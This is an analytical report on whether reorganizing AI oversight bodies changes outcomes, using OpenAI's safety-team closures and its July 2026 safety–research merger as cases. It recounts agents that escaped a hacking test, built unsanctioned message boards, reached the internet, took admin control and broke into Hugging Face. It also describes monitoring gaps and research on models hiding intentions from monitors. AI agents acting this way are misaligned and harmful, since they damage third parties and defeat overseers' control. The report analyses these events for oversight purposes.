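# When Reorganizing AI Oversight Bodies Changes Outcomes and When It Changes Only Appearances

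## What oversight bodies do and how a reorganization can be judged

An AI oversight body is a team, committee, institute or office whose job is to examine AI systems or their developers for risk, and to report or act on what it finds. Such bodies exist inside AI companies, on their boards of directors and in governments. In recent years, companies and governments have created, moved, renamed, merged and closed many of them. Whether a reorganization strengthens oversight, weakens it or does neither depends on how it changes what the body can do and what it does, which the announcement alone seldom shows.

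Company safety teams work closest to the systems. They design safeguards, review product launches and carry out pre-deployment evaluation, which tests a model for dangerous abilities or behavior before its release. They are most concerned with frontier models, which are among the most capable at the time. Board committees sit above management and consist of a few directors who receive safety reports and, in some companies, can hold back a release. Government institutes, which are outside the companies, test models, mostly by agreement with the developers. They also publish testing methods and advise other officials, but few can order a company to do anything.

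An organization can close an oversight body and disperse its staff, as OpenAI did with several safety teams between 2024 and early 2026. It can also merge the body with another unit under one head, as OpenAI did when it combined safety with research in July 2026. Renaming a body may come with a new mission, as when the British government turned its AI Safety Institute into the AI Security Institute. Some organizations move oversight staff into the groups that build products, as Microsoft and Meta did with their responsible AI staff. An organization can also create a new body, such as a safety committee of a company's board. These changes often happen together, and a company can close one team and create another with the same people on the same day.

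### From structure to outcome

The type of reorganization does not determine its effect. A company loses little by closing a team that nobody listened to, while a new name can accompany a real cut in what an institute may examine. Judging the effect requires following a chain of four links.

An oversight body's structure consists of its name, organization chart, membership list and written mandate. Structure is supposed to give the body oversight capacity, meaning powers, staff, money, computing power, and access to models and information. The body uses that capacity to produce output, such as evaluations, reviews and reports. Output is worth having because of its outcomes, which are the changes the body causes, such as a delayed release, an added safeguard or an incident caught earlier.

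A reorganization directly changes only an oversight body's structure, and that change may not lead to changes in capacity, output or outcomes. A new committee may have a charter but no staff, and so no capacity. A well-staffed team may spend its year on other work and produce little output. Or the team may write thorough reports that no manager acts on, leaving outcomes as they were. A change of name, chart or membership is cosmetic if it leaves capacity, output and outcomes as they were. Capacity can also fall while the chart stays the same, for instance when experienced staff leave and nobody replaces them.

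### Decoupling

Sociologists use the term "decoupling" for a gap between an organization's formal structure and what its people do day to day. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) tried to explain why formal structure kept spreading even though field researchers kept finding that people broke the rules, left decisions unimplemented and inspected work too vaguely to steer it. These findings conflicted with the assumption of theorists at the time that organizations set up departments and rules because these are the most effective way to coordinate complicated work.

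Meyer and Rowan argued that organizations adopt formal structures because these confer legitimacy. People share beliefs about which parts a proper organization has, such as a personnel department or a research unit. An organization with those parts gains trust and money and is more likely to survive, however well or badly the parts work. One of their examples comes close to AI oversight. Once safety and pollution become public issues, and related professions and programs become established in law and public opinion, organizations add them.

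Because close inspection would expose the misfit between the structure and the work, Meyer and Rowan argue, organizations loosen the tie between the two. They list several signs of this. Managers delegate the work to professionals and stop inspecting it. Goals become vague, or a category replaces a result, as when hospitals "treat, not cure" patients. Organizations drop data on performance, and inspection becomes ceremonial. Boards of trustees, accrediting agencies and governments go along with this because they find it more stable to accept credentials at face value than to check them. An organization can also promise reform, though this concedes that its present structure does not work. A reorganization announced under criticism can serve as such a promise.

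In this theory, most people in a decoupled organization act in good faith, and their informal cooperation often gets the work done. Meyer and Rowan took no position on whether such organizations are less effective overall, and they argued from examples, mainly schools and hospitals, rather than measurements. They expected the gap between formal structure and actual work to be widest where output is hard to appraise. AI oversight fits that description because nobody can readily count the accidents a review prevented.

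Later researchers found the gap in firms. *Explaining Institutional Decoupling* (Westphal and Zajac, 2001) followed large US corporations that had adopted stock buyback programs at a time of outside pressure to show control over managers. Some carried out the programs, while others' plans stayed largely symbolic. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews about 17 multinationals. It found that firms under identical pressure decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons, some intentionally and some without anyone planning it, so a gap doesn't prove deceit. Research on workplace safety calls the problem a "sidecar", a term that *Lost in Translation* (Voxted, Kappel and Hasle) uses for a stated safety policy that runs alongside the management of the work without influencing it.

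An organization can follow its policy and still fail to achieve the policy's purpose. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012), a review of the research, argues that scholars had concentrated on the gap between policy and practice and overlooked a more common one between means and ends. An AI company with a means–ends gap runs every test it promised, but the tests miss the danger it adopted them to detect. In the chain above, this gap breaks the link between output and outcome, whereas a policy–practice gap breaks the link between structure and output. The paper names three consequences of a means–ends gap: internal structures grow more complex, resources drift away from core goals, and organizations reform constantly. Frequent reorganization may therefore be a sign that an organization does not know what works.

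### The three questions of US prosecutors

Federal prosecutors in the United States have to tell real oversight from decorative oversight as a matter of routine. When they decide whether to charge a company, and what penalty to seek, they weigh its compliance program, the staff and procedures by which the company tries to keep its people within the law. A company under investigation has every reason to show them an impressive chart. The Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) gives prosecutors three questions to put to any such program:

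1. Is it well designed?
2. Is it adequately resourced and empowered to function effectively?
3. Does it work in practice?

To answer the first question, prosecutors look at whether the company has identified its own main risks and applies more scrutiny where the risk is greater. The second question is meant to identify what the department calls a "paper program", so prosecutors ask who the compliance staff report to, how many of them leave, whether managers have refused their requests for resources, and whether any deal was stopped or changed because they objected. For the third, prosecutors examine the program's track record, how the company searched for root causes after misconduct, and what the board did with audit findings.

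On December 3, 2026, Attorney General Todd Blanche extended this approach to AI. *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026) reports that his memorandum supplements the 2024 guidance and applies the same three questions to "Super Intelligence", the administration's official term for AI. Prosecutors are to examine what a company permitted its AI systems to do, who was responsible for oversight, and whether the controls were a reasonable response to the risk. Instructing a system to "follow the law" is not enough by itself. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the nine-page memo creates no new legal regime and that the department says it is not a "general regulator" of AI.

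The three questions have limits for judging AI safety. They are based on prosecutors' experience with cases, and the Department of Justice presents the topics under them as neither a checklist nor a formula. They also concern lawbreaking, while an AI model can be dangerous even if no one has broken a law. They still apply because they match the steps in the chain: the first concerns structure, the second capacity, and the third output and outcomes.

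### Eight signs to compare before and after

Applying the questions to an AI oversight body gives eight signs that an outsider can look for before and after a reorganization. Each sign can be misleading.

A *decision right* is the recognized power to delay, stop or set conditions on a training run or a release. Published safety policies, board charters and statutes show who holds it on paper. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores companies' written policies. One company earned 90% for having a board committee that oversees risk decisions, largely because one sentence gives the board or its risk management committee the final say. The same company earned 10% for involving external auditors and nothing for governing bodies outside the board. Because these scores measure only what is written, a company could score well even if its committee had never refused anything.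 Documents can also understate a team's influence, since executives may heed a team that has no formal power.

The *reporting line* is the chain of managers a body answers to, who can overrule or dismiss its staff. Company announcements and job titles usually reveal it. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) proposes a unit inside each developer that evaluates the company's risk management independently of senior management and reports directly to the board, but warns that senior managers can capture such a unit. Reporting to the board gives the unit less independence if an executive sets its pay and promotions, so prosecutors ask who decides them, how often control staff meet directors, and whether senior managers attend those meetings.

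*Resources* are staff, money and computing power. Outsiders can track them through government budgets, job advertisements and press reports of headcount. These figures mislead when staff keep their titles but work on products instead, or when a team stays the same size while the company doubles in size. The Department of Justice therefore has prosecutors compare what a company spends on detecting risk with what it spends on finding market opportunities.

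*Access* to models and information determines what a body can find. Developers sometimes state who tested a new model, and when, in the reports they publish with it. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) treats access to sensitive information as one of four design choices on which an audit's credibility depends, along with scope, frequency and whether the auditors are in-house or external. Access can range from months with the model's inner workings to a few days with an early version that differs from the released one.

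The *share of activity examined* is the number of launches, models or projects a body reviewed, divided by the total number. Companies rarely publish the total, but an outsider can compare a list of released models with a list of published evaluations. A month of testing and a signature each count as one review, so the share can rise because reviews became shallower. The share also depends on what is counted. The 2025 audit paper separates controls on models, on the systems built around them and on the company's governance, and a body can cover all the controls on models without examining the other two kinds. A higher share is not always better; prosecutors may give credit to a program that concentrates on the highest risks.

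A *record of use* consists of the documented occasions on which a body used its powers. Announced delays, published conditions on a release and sworn testimony all count. If the record is empty, the body may have had no cause to act, acted in secret or had no power, or product teams may have corrected their plans in advance because they expected it to act. A long record can consist of trivial objections. The record also depends on whether the company keeps records, and Robinson reports that prosecutors will now ask whether a company's files "permit a reliable account" of the instructions, decisions and warnings around its use of AI.

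*Follow-up of findings* is what managers do about the problems the body reports. An outsider can look for evidence of it by comparing successive versions of a model's safety documentation or reading a government's formal reply to an institute's report. But a manager can mark a finding as closed without repairing anything, and engineers can block the one prompt the testers used without fixing the underlying weakness.

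*Outside verification* means that someone with no stake in the result has checked the body's work. Outsiders can see who the auditor was, what the audit covered and whether a report was published. When the Department of Justice (2026) announced its AI guidance, Associate Deputy Attorney General Stephen Weiss urged companies to "welcome independent testing". But the company often chooses and pays the auditor and sets the audit's scope, and the auditor may confirm only that a procedure exists. An outside inspection can therefore be ceremonial, in Meyer and Rowan's sense, as easily as an internal one.

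An oversight body's reporting line and headcount are the easiest signs to see, but they are only loosely connected to outcomes. Whether the body has used its powers and whether the company followed up on its findings are much more closely connected, but companies disclose this information least.

### Why cause is hard to show

A fall in incidents after a reorganization does not show that the reorganization caused it, even if the signs also improve. Leaders tend to reorganize after an accident or a scandal, when things have gone unusually badly, and an unusually bad year tends to precede a better one by chance alone. Statisticians call this regression toward the mean. The accident or scandal also makes people more careful for a while, whether or not anyone reorganizes.

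The effect of a reorganization is hard to isolate because other things usually change at the same time. A company may close a safety team in the same quarter in which it appoints a new head of research, rewrites its release policy and ships a stronger model. In some other industries, researchers have been able to compare organizations that reorganized with similar ones that did not. That is harder with frontier AI developers because there are only a handful of them, and they differ in almost everything that matters.

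Oversight bodies' successes are also often secret. The press reports failures, but not the faults that a reviewer persuades engineers to repair before launch, and companies have good security reasons to keep some findings confidential. The public record therefore understates what working bodies achieve. It can also make idle bodies look better than they are, because a body that avoids inspection produces little data that could count against it.

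Even complete incident counts are ambiguous, because more reported incidents may mean worse behavior or better detection. The Department of Justice tells prosecutors that misconduct alone does not show that a compliance program failed, and that a program that detected the misconduct was probably working. The department says that deciding whether a program was working at the time of an offense is one of the hardest judgments prosecutors make, even though they can compel a company to hand over documents.

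The worst outcomes are also rare, so a year without a serious incident is only weak evidence that oversight held up. In an invented example, if each launch carries a 1% chance of a serious incident and a company makes 40 launches a year, the chance of a year without one is 0.99 to the 40th power, or about 67%. If a bad reorganization doubles the risk to 2% per launch, that chance is still about 45%. A year without an incident is therefore only about one and a half times as likely under the lower risk as under the higher.

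### An invented example

A hypothetical company has a central safety team of 20 people. In one year, the team reviews 30 of the company's 40 launches and blocks 4. The company then closes the team and assigns its members to the product groups. The next year, the same 20 people review 36 of 40 launches and block none.

The company's spokesperson can truthfully say that no reviewer lost a job and that the share of launches examined rose from 75% to 90%, while a critic can truthfully say that the number of launches blocked fell from 4 to 0. That drop is unlikely to be luck. If the 4 blocks had been scattered at random over the 66 reviews of both years, all of them would land in the first year about 4% of the time.

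Fixing problems earlier would explain the figures. Reviewers who sit beside the engineers see a design months before launch and get faults removed while they are still easy to fix. By the time of the formal review, nothing is left to block. Reviews are also easier to arrange, so there are more of them.

A loss of power among the reviewers would explain these figures equally well. The reviewers now answer to the managers whose launches they review, and who also decide their promotions. They present serious objections as suggestions, and the number of reviews rises because a review is no longer likely to delay a launch. The 4 launches that were not reviewed might even be the riskiest of the year.

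To decide between the two, people from outside the product groups could apply the old team's standard to the 36 reviewed products as they were released. The old team blocked 4 launches in 30 reviews, so at that rate about 5 of the 36 should fail. If about that many do fail, the reviewers have lost the power to stop a launch, or the will to use it. If none fail, the products had no faults that the old team would have blocked when they were released, and the engineers' change records can be checked to see whether reviewers had such faults removed or the company launched safer products that year.

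## OpenAI's closed safety teams, 2024 to early 2026

Between May 2024 and early 2026, OpenAI closed its Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment teams, which worked on the risks of advanced AI or on preparing for it. Each time, it moved the remaining staff to other teams. According to OpenAI's published descriptions, none of the three had authority to decide on releases, and a separate team, Preparedness, tested new models for dangerous abilities. Closing the three teams could therefore have reduced research, advice or internal objections, but could not have removed a team's power to block a release.

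### Superalignment and the promised computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment (making AI systems do what people intend). Alignment methods at the time relied on people judging a model's answers, and OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) argued that people could not reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. The team planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a human, and then run it with vast amounts of computing power. First it needed ways for AI to help people grade work they could not grade alone, and automated searches for bad behavior. Finally, researchers would deliberately train misaligned models to see whether their tests caught them. OpenAI set itself four years to solve the core technical problems.

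The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike announced in mid-May 2024 that they were leaving. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that OpenAI then told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. The company said it had moved the researchers into its broader research division. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, contrasted this with keeping them "cloistered". Sutskever founded a new company, Safe Superintelligence, and Leike joined OpenAI's competitor Anthropic.

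Leike publicly gave his reasons, writing that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities until they reached "a breaking point", as OODA Loop reported. He said that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products", that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that its research had become increasingly difficult.

The treatment described in that last complaint conflicted with a public promise. When OpenAI founded the team in July 2023, it pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment. The team was its "chief basic research bet" on that problem, but OpenAI expected many other teams to contribute. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first with most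 of it in the fourth year. Because the last reading was possible, a team that received only 1% in its first year could not prove that OpenAI had broken its promise.

Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received close to 20%. Its computing power came from the company's ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra chips between those reviews, but leaders routinely refused Superalignment's requests, the sources said. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. Neither they nor OpenAI replied to Kahn. Chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman responded to Leike's posts by thanking him and writing that safety work had to keep rising "to match the stakes of each new model", but they did not address the 20%.

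Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their stock in the company, and some may have had a grievance. But Leike complained about computing power under his own name. OODA Loop relayed a similar account from a member of the team, who may have been one of Kahn's six. In April 2026 Tech Brew summarized an investigation by *The New Yorker*, which put the team's actual share of computing power at about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

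A shortage of chips would prove little by itself, since AI researchers nearly always want more. At an event recorded by OpenAI (2025), Joshua Achiam, who later led Mission Alignment, said that researchers routinely told him they lacked computing power and that the safety teams also wished they could run more experiments. Superalignment's case is different because leaders turned down its requests for computing power while its total was far below the amount they had publicly pledged. Even if the pledge was too vague to break in its first year, the refusals show that the team lacked a resource it needed while it still formally existed.

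The team had also lost one of its two leaders, Sutskever, months before it closed. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, with Sutskever voting in favor, and reinstated him within days. Sutskever never returned to work, though he formally left only in May 2024. Some reports said he led the team remotely in those months, but Kahn's sources said he had no access to its work and no part in directing it. They also described him as the only member with enough influence to win arguments over computing power. Five sources said the team's shortage of computing power worsened after November, while another said it had existed from the start. Either way, the team's capacity fell well before it closed. It still published research, but one source said the lack of computing power held back its more ambitious ideas.

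### AGI Readiness

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team advised the company on whether it could handle increasingly powerful AI and whether the world was ready to manage such systems, according to Newsio's *OpenAI disbands another safety team, head advisor for 'AGI Readiness' resigns* (2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI about as capable as a person. Miles Brundage, previously OpenAI's head of policy research, led the team. OpenAI does not appear to have published the team's size.

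Brundage announced in October 2024 that he was leaving and that the team would close. He wrote that he had done what he set out to do at OpenAI, that his research would have more impact from outside, and that he wanted to be less biased. Beebom's *OpenAI Exodus Continues* reported that he also wanted more freedom to publish. OpenAI's public statement was more about Brundage than the team. According to NBC DFW, a spokesperson said the company fully supported his decision and was confident he would keep raising the standard of policymaking. Brundage also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading AI company was ready for AGI, and that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial.

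Quartz reported that the team's economists moved to the group of OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and that the others went to various teams. Some of the team's projects went to Mission Alignment, which was then a month old. Rosie Campbell, a policy researcher who had worked closely with Brundage, left soon afterwards. In a farewell message to colleagues, Campbell cited Brundage's departure and the end of the team as reasons to continue the work elsewhere.

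An advisory team has influence if executives listen to it or if it can take its conclusions to the public. Brundage's wish to publish more freely suggests that the team's ability to reach the public had narrowed before it closed. Outsiders cannot judge whether executives listened, because OpenAI has not disclosed what the team advised or which decisions changed as a result. When the team closed, OpenAI lost a group whose job included telling the company that it was unprepared, but no public record shows that the company had ever acted on such a warning.

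### Mission Alignment

Altman announced on September 25, 2024, that Achiam would lead a new team called Mission Alignment. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* revealed that OpenAI disbanded the team in early 2026, moved its seven employees to other teams and gave Achiam the title of chief futurist. In *Introducing Our Chief Futurist*, Achiam presented this as a move to a new role, studying how the world will change in response to AI.

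Reports disagreed about what the seven people had done. *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as 'Chief Futurist'* (Panda, 2026) described a team formed to work on the company's AI models. Platformer wrote that OpenAI had created it to promote the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Closing the team removed people who made models safer if Panda was right, but very little oversight if Platformer was.

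OpenAI's own descriptions support Platformer's account. In its biography of Achiam, the company described his job as helping the organization with "defining and evangelizing the mission". At the 2025 event, the host credited his team with much of OpenAI's work with its community of outside experts, and mentioned meetings with philanthropists and university faculty. In a talk that OpenAI (2026) published after the change, Achiam said he had begun at the company in technical safety research and gradually moved to larger questions about society. As head of Mission Alignment, he said, he had concentrated on AI's effects on international security, on how philanthropies could use AI, and on new kinds of risk that existing safety frameworks might not cover.

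Other teams did the technical work, including the similarly named Alignment team. OpenAI advertised for that team in August 2024 (*Researcher, Alignment*, 2024), a month before Mission Alignment existed, and was still recruiting for it after Mission Alignment closed. The later advertisement, also titled *Researcher, Alignment*, describes experiments on whether models follow human intent and on how people can supervise them. A third OpenAI advertisement, *Researcher, Misalignment Research*, is for a group in the separate Safety Systems division that studies how future AGI could become misaligned.

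Closing Mission Alignment therefore removed little capacity to examine models. The most relevant loss was the work on risks outside existing frameworks, which might have narrowed a means–ends gap. Achiam intended to keep thinking about such questions as chief futurist, with one colleague instead of a team of seven. He also planned to argue for the public interest in internal discussions and to publish an essay about every two weeks. By August 2026 he had left OpenAI, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). In less than two years, the projects that had passed from AGI Readiness to Mission Alignment had lost that second team and then its former leader.

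### Alignment research before and after May 2024

Of the three closings, only Superalignment's could have had much effect on OpenAI's published alignment research. One way to look for an effect is to list the main papers led by OpenAI staff that propose or test a method for making a model follow human intent, or for detecting when it does not. Such a list would leave out policy papers, tests of dangerous abilities and the safety documents that accompany releases.

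Three papers from the year to mid-May 2024 meet it. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (May 2023), which predates the Superalignment team, rewarded a model for each correct step of a mathematical argument instead of only for the right answer. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (December 2023), the team's best-known paper, had a weak model supervise a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising a superintelligence. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (April 2024) trained models to prioritize a developer's instructions over conflicting text from less trusted sources.

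Seven papers from the following year meet this criterion. In June and July 2024 OpenAI published *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, on finding recognizable concepts inside a model; *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, on models that help people check code; *Prover-Verifier Games*, on training a model to write solutions that a weaker one can check; and *Rule Based Rewards*, on using written rules to train safe behavior. *Deliberative Alignment* (December 2024) taught models to reason about the text of a safety policy before answering. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (January 2025) found that more time to reason often made models harder to trick. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (March 2025) showed that a second model could catch cheating by reading a model's written reasoning, and that heavy penalties for suspicious reasoning could teach the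 model to hide its intentions.

The count rose from three to seven after the closing, but papers appear months after the work is done. Leike is a coauthor of the first three papers from the summer of 2024, which means much of that work dates from before he left. Counting those three in the earlier year gives six papers before the closing and four after. With numbers this small, adding or dropping a paper or two could change the comparison again. Still, the list shows that OpenAI did not stop doing alignment research when it closed the team.

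A published paper shows that skilled people had the time, computing power and permission to finish a piece of research. It does not show whether anyone examined a particular launch or whether a manager changed a plan because of the findings. A company can also keep important work secret, or publish less because its lawyers have become more cautious. *Deliberative Alignment* is the most informative paper on the list here because OpenAI used the method to train its reasoning models, so the research led to a safeguard in a product.

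### Spreading the staff or losing the objectors

That paper is good evidence for the optimistic reading of the closings, that spreading safety staff through the company puts their knowledge where people build the models. Altman and Brockman leaned toward this view in their reply to Leike, which called for "a very tight feedback loop" and for harmony between safety and capabilities. They put more weight on testing models under development than on theories about future ones. A separate team has to compete for computing power, as Superalignment did without success, whereas a safety researcher on a major training project can share that project's resources. Holmes thought the change might be a good idea but granted that critics had good reason to doubt it.

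On the pessimistic reading, the closings removed the people whose job was to object. Dispersed researchers answer to managers who have models to ship, and they have no safety team leader to take their objections higher. Superalignment's experience also supports this reading, because its sources traced much of its difficulty to the lack of one senior advocate, which a dispersed group lacks by design. Brundage seems to have had a similar worry when he warned on leaving that OpenAI would not make the right decisions if its staff gave in to "groupthink".

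OpenAI has not published what the 25 members of Superalignment were working on a year later or how often their objections changed a plan, and an outsider would need to know both to choose between the readings. The departures weaken the optimistic reading, because safety staff can spread their knowledge through a company only if they stay. John Schulman, the cofounder who took over alignment work after Leike, left within three months to concentrate on alignment at Anthropic, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Chief Technology Officer Mira Murati to Leave Company*. The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo said in August 2024 that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety remained (Fortune, *Exodus at OpenAI*, 2024). Kokotajlo had resigned because he no longer trusted the company's leaders, and his count includes people who left before Superalignment closed, but it still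 suggests that OpenAI had far fewer specialists to spread among its teams than the size of the original groups would imply.

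## OpenAI's merger of safety and research in July 2026

The teams that OpenAI closed between 2024 and early 2026 did research or gave advice. In July 2026 the company reorganized the staff who test new models for danger and design their safeguards, and put them under the same executive as research. Over the next three months it paused some of its training, delayed one model and withheld another. The order of events suggests that an accident and a written policy influenced these decisions more than the reorganization did, but OpenAI has not said who made the decisions.

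### The merger and the dispute over the Preparedness team

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, announced the merger in a memo to staff. The safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head while the company looked for a successor. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed safety under a research leader. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocates who track OpenAI's promises to state regulators, says Heidecke announced his departure days before OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face in mid-July.

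Mark Chen argued in a memo that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. Critics answered that safety staff who report to a research executive are less independent than staff with their own reporting line, and will find it harder to delay a launch. If Chen was right, safety staff are likely to begin influencing decisions long before a launch, such as whether to continue a training run. OpenAI is likely to delay and block fewer launches if the critics were right.

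A second change followed within weeks. On August 17, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had shut down its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team had tested models for dangerous abilities and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI replied the next day, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." A spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

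The newspaper and OpenAI disagree about whether a team still exists, but they describe much the same arrangement. The newspaper reported that OpenAI had assigned subjects such as biology and cybersecurity to senior staff in existing teams, and OpenAI also described a separate leader for each subject in its reply. Nobody appears to have lost a job. The group's capacity, as distinct from its structure, depends on whether the same people have as much time for the work as before and whether anyone weighs the different risks together. OpenAI has not published figures or descriptions of duties that would show either.

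Constantin argued that no single team now has a complete view of the risks. If so, this would matter most for dangers that span several subjects. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, combined hacking skill with unauthorized cooperation among AI agents, so a cybersecurity specialist and an alignment specialist might each have seen only part of it. Every subject leader reports to Jain, who could combine what they find but is also responsible for the rest of safety systems.

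The Preparedness team had changed leaders before. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported that Joaquin Quiñonero Candela stopped leading it within a year of taking over to become an intern on a healthcare team. Axios reported that OpenAI also lost Sandhini Agarwal, who had earlier led AI safety teams, in July 2026, and that its head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left soon afterwards. These departures reduced the company's safety experience whether or not the Preparedness team kept its name.

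### Warnings before the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking an internal test of hacking ability escaped their closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble two months earlier.

According to OpenAI's technical report of August 26, an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own with software tools) left a note for other agents on an internal server on May 12. More notes followed, until the agents had a message board that nobody had intended. By May 26 some agents had reached the internet, which was forbidden, and around that time an internal team noticed both this and the message board. The leaders who handled the next stage of the problem, in July, did not know about the board or understand what the communication meant.

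On June 27 a security tool raised an alarm. Responders traced the activity to agents in a hacking test called ExploitGym, which were using the message board and moving through the network. The on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported. On July 4 the agents' activity crashed the server, and responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. The responders made repairs and let the hacking tests resume on July 7. The next day, agents built a new message board.

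The agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13. Hugging Face disclosed an attack on July 16 without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On July 20, after an alarm about its internal network, OpenAI first found evidence that its models were responsible. The attack had ended about a week earlier.

OpenAI says it should have responded earlier to some of the signs. A critical commentary, *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, argues that a team repeatedly saw agents using the message board and decided not to intervene or tell its superiors. OpenAI's report describes no such decision in May, but on either account the information did not reach people who could have acted on it. The June 27 alarm is a clearer case, because responders identified the source and still let the test continue.

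OpenAI also had software that could have helped, which reads the reasoning a model writes down while working and flags signs of misbehavior. The company ran it on many large training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that these monitors "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". OpenAI estimates that the monitoring system it had in August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too favorable, because OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from investigating the incident. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in October 2026 that an outside test had found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on July 21.

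Staff may also have had too much to monitor. In a letter to OpenAI about the attack, fifteen state attorneys general quoted press reports that the company often ran several tests at once and that employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data (Iowa Attorney General, 2026).

The merger cannot have caused the failures of May and June, which came before it, and the reported breakup of Preparedness came at the end of July, after the attack had ended. The decision to resume testing on July 7 and the week of unnoticed activity that followed were closer to the merger. Axios, citing Wired, described a "messy reorganization" of the teams overseeing alignment at about this time. Confusion over who was in charge might have slowed the response, but no published account reports this, and the gap in monitoring existed before the merger.

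Outsiders have examined only part of this history. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent group, to analyze only the events of July 7 to July 13. That period includes the attack but not the May sightings or the June 27 decision, which provide most of the evidence about oversight. OpenAI's own account is the main source for those earlier events.

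### Astra and the "Critical" threshold

While OpenAI was investigating the attack, it found that an unreleased model, Astra, might itself be dangerous. It judged the model by its Preparedness Framework, a written policy on which safeguards each dangerous capability requires and when a halt is required. OpenAI first published the framework in December 2023 and last revised it in April 2025. Under the framework, a model can reach a "High" or "Critical" level in areas such as cybersecurity.

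OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) counts a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two criteria. The first is that it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and build working attacks on them, without human help. The second is that it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a broad goal. OpenAI concluded on the night of August 6 that it "cannot rule out" this level for Astra, and announced this the next day.

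Eleven days later, in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company disclosed that it had also paused some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that OpenAI had never before paused any of its AI development over safety. The main decisions of the summer were these:

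| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| July 20–25 | Blocked the ExploitGym test and shut down the research model behind most of the attack | The attack on Hugging Face |
| Two weeks, over by August 18 | Paused reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | To secure its research systems and extend monitoring |
| August 7 | Paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls | Astra might be Critical |
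| In force by August 18 | Held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run | To test safeguards and alignment on smaller runs first |
| August 28 | Restarted that run | New safety and security requirements were in place |
| September 1 | Formally designated Astra as Critical | More evidence from tests |
| September 3 | Released GPT-6 Astra | Safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm sufficiently |
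| Reported September 28 | Withheld GPT-6.1 Astra | It "didn't quite meet the bar" |

OpenAI uses "we" in its posts on these decisions and names no one. Under the framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group is responsible for judging whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are sufficient, but the company has not said whether that group made the August 7 finding or approved the release. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, explained the pause to reporters but may not have ordered it. The roles of Glaese, Jain, Mark Chen and the board's safety committee are not public. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* also attributes the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra to the company.

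### What changed in monitoring

The new monitoring rules are the best-documented change in oversight capacity. OpenAI now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and all tests in which a model uses tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These rules would therefore have covered ExploitGym. For Astra, OpenAI also requires monitoring of all other tool use.

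OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models being monitored, though the figure varies widely by workload. This is an estimate of current use, unlike the 20% that OpenAI once promised to its Superalignment team. Devoting that much computing power to monitoring is a change that goes beyond the organization chart.

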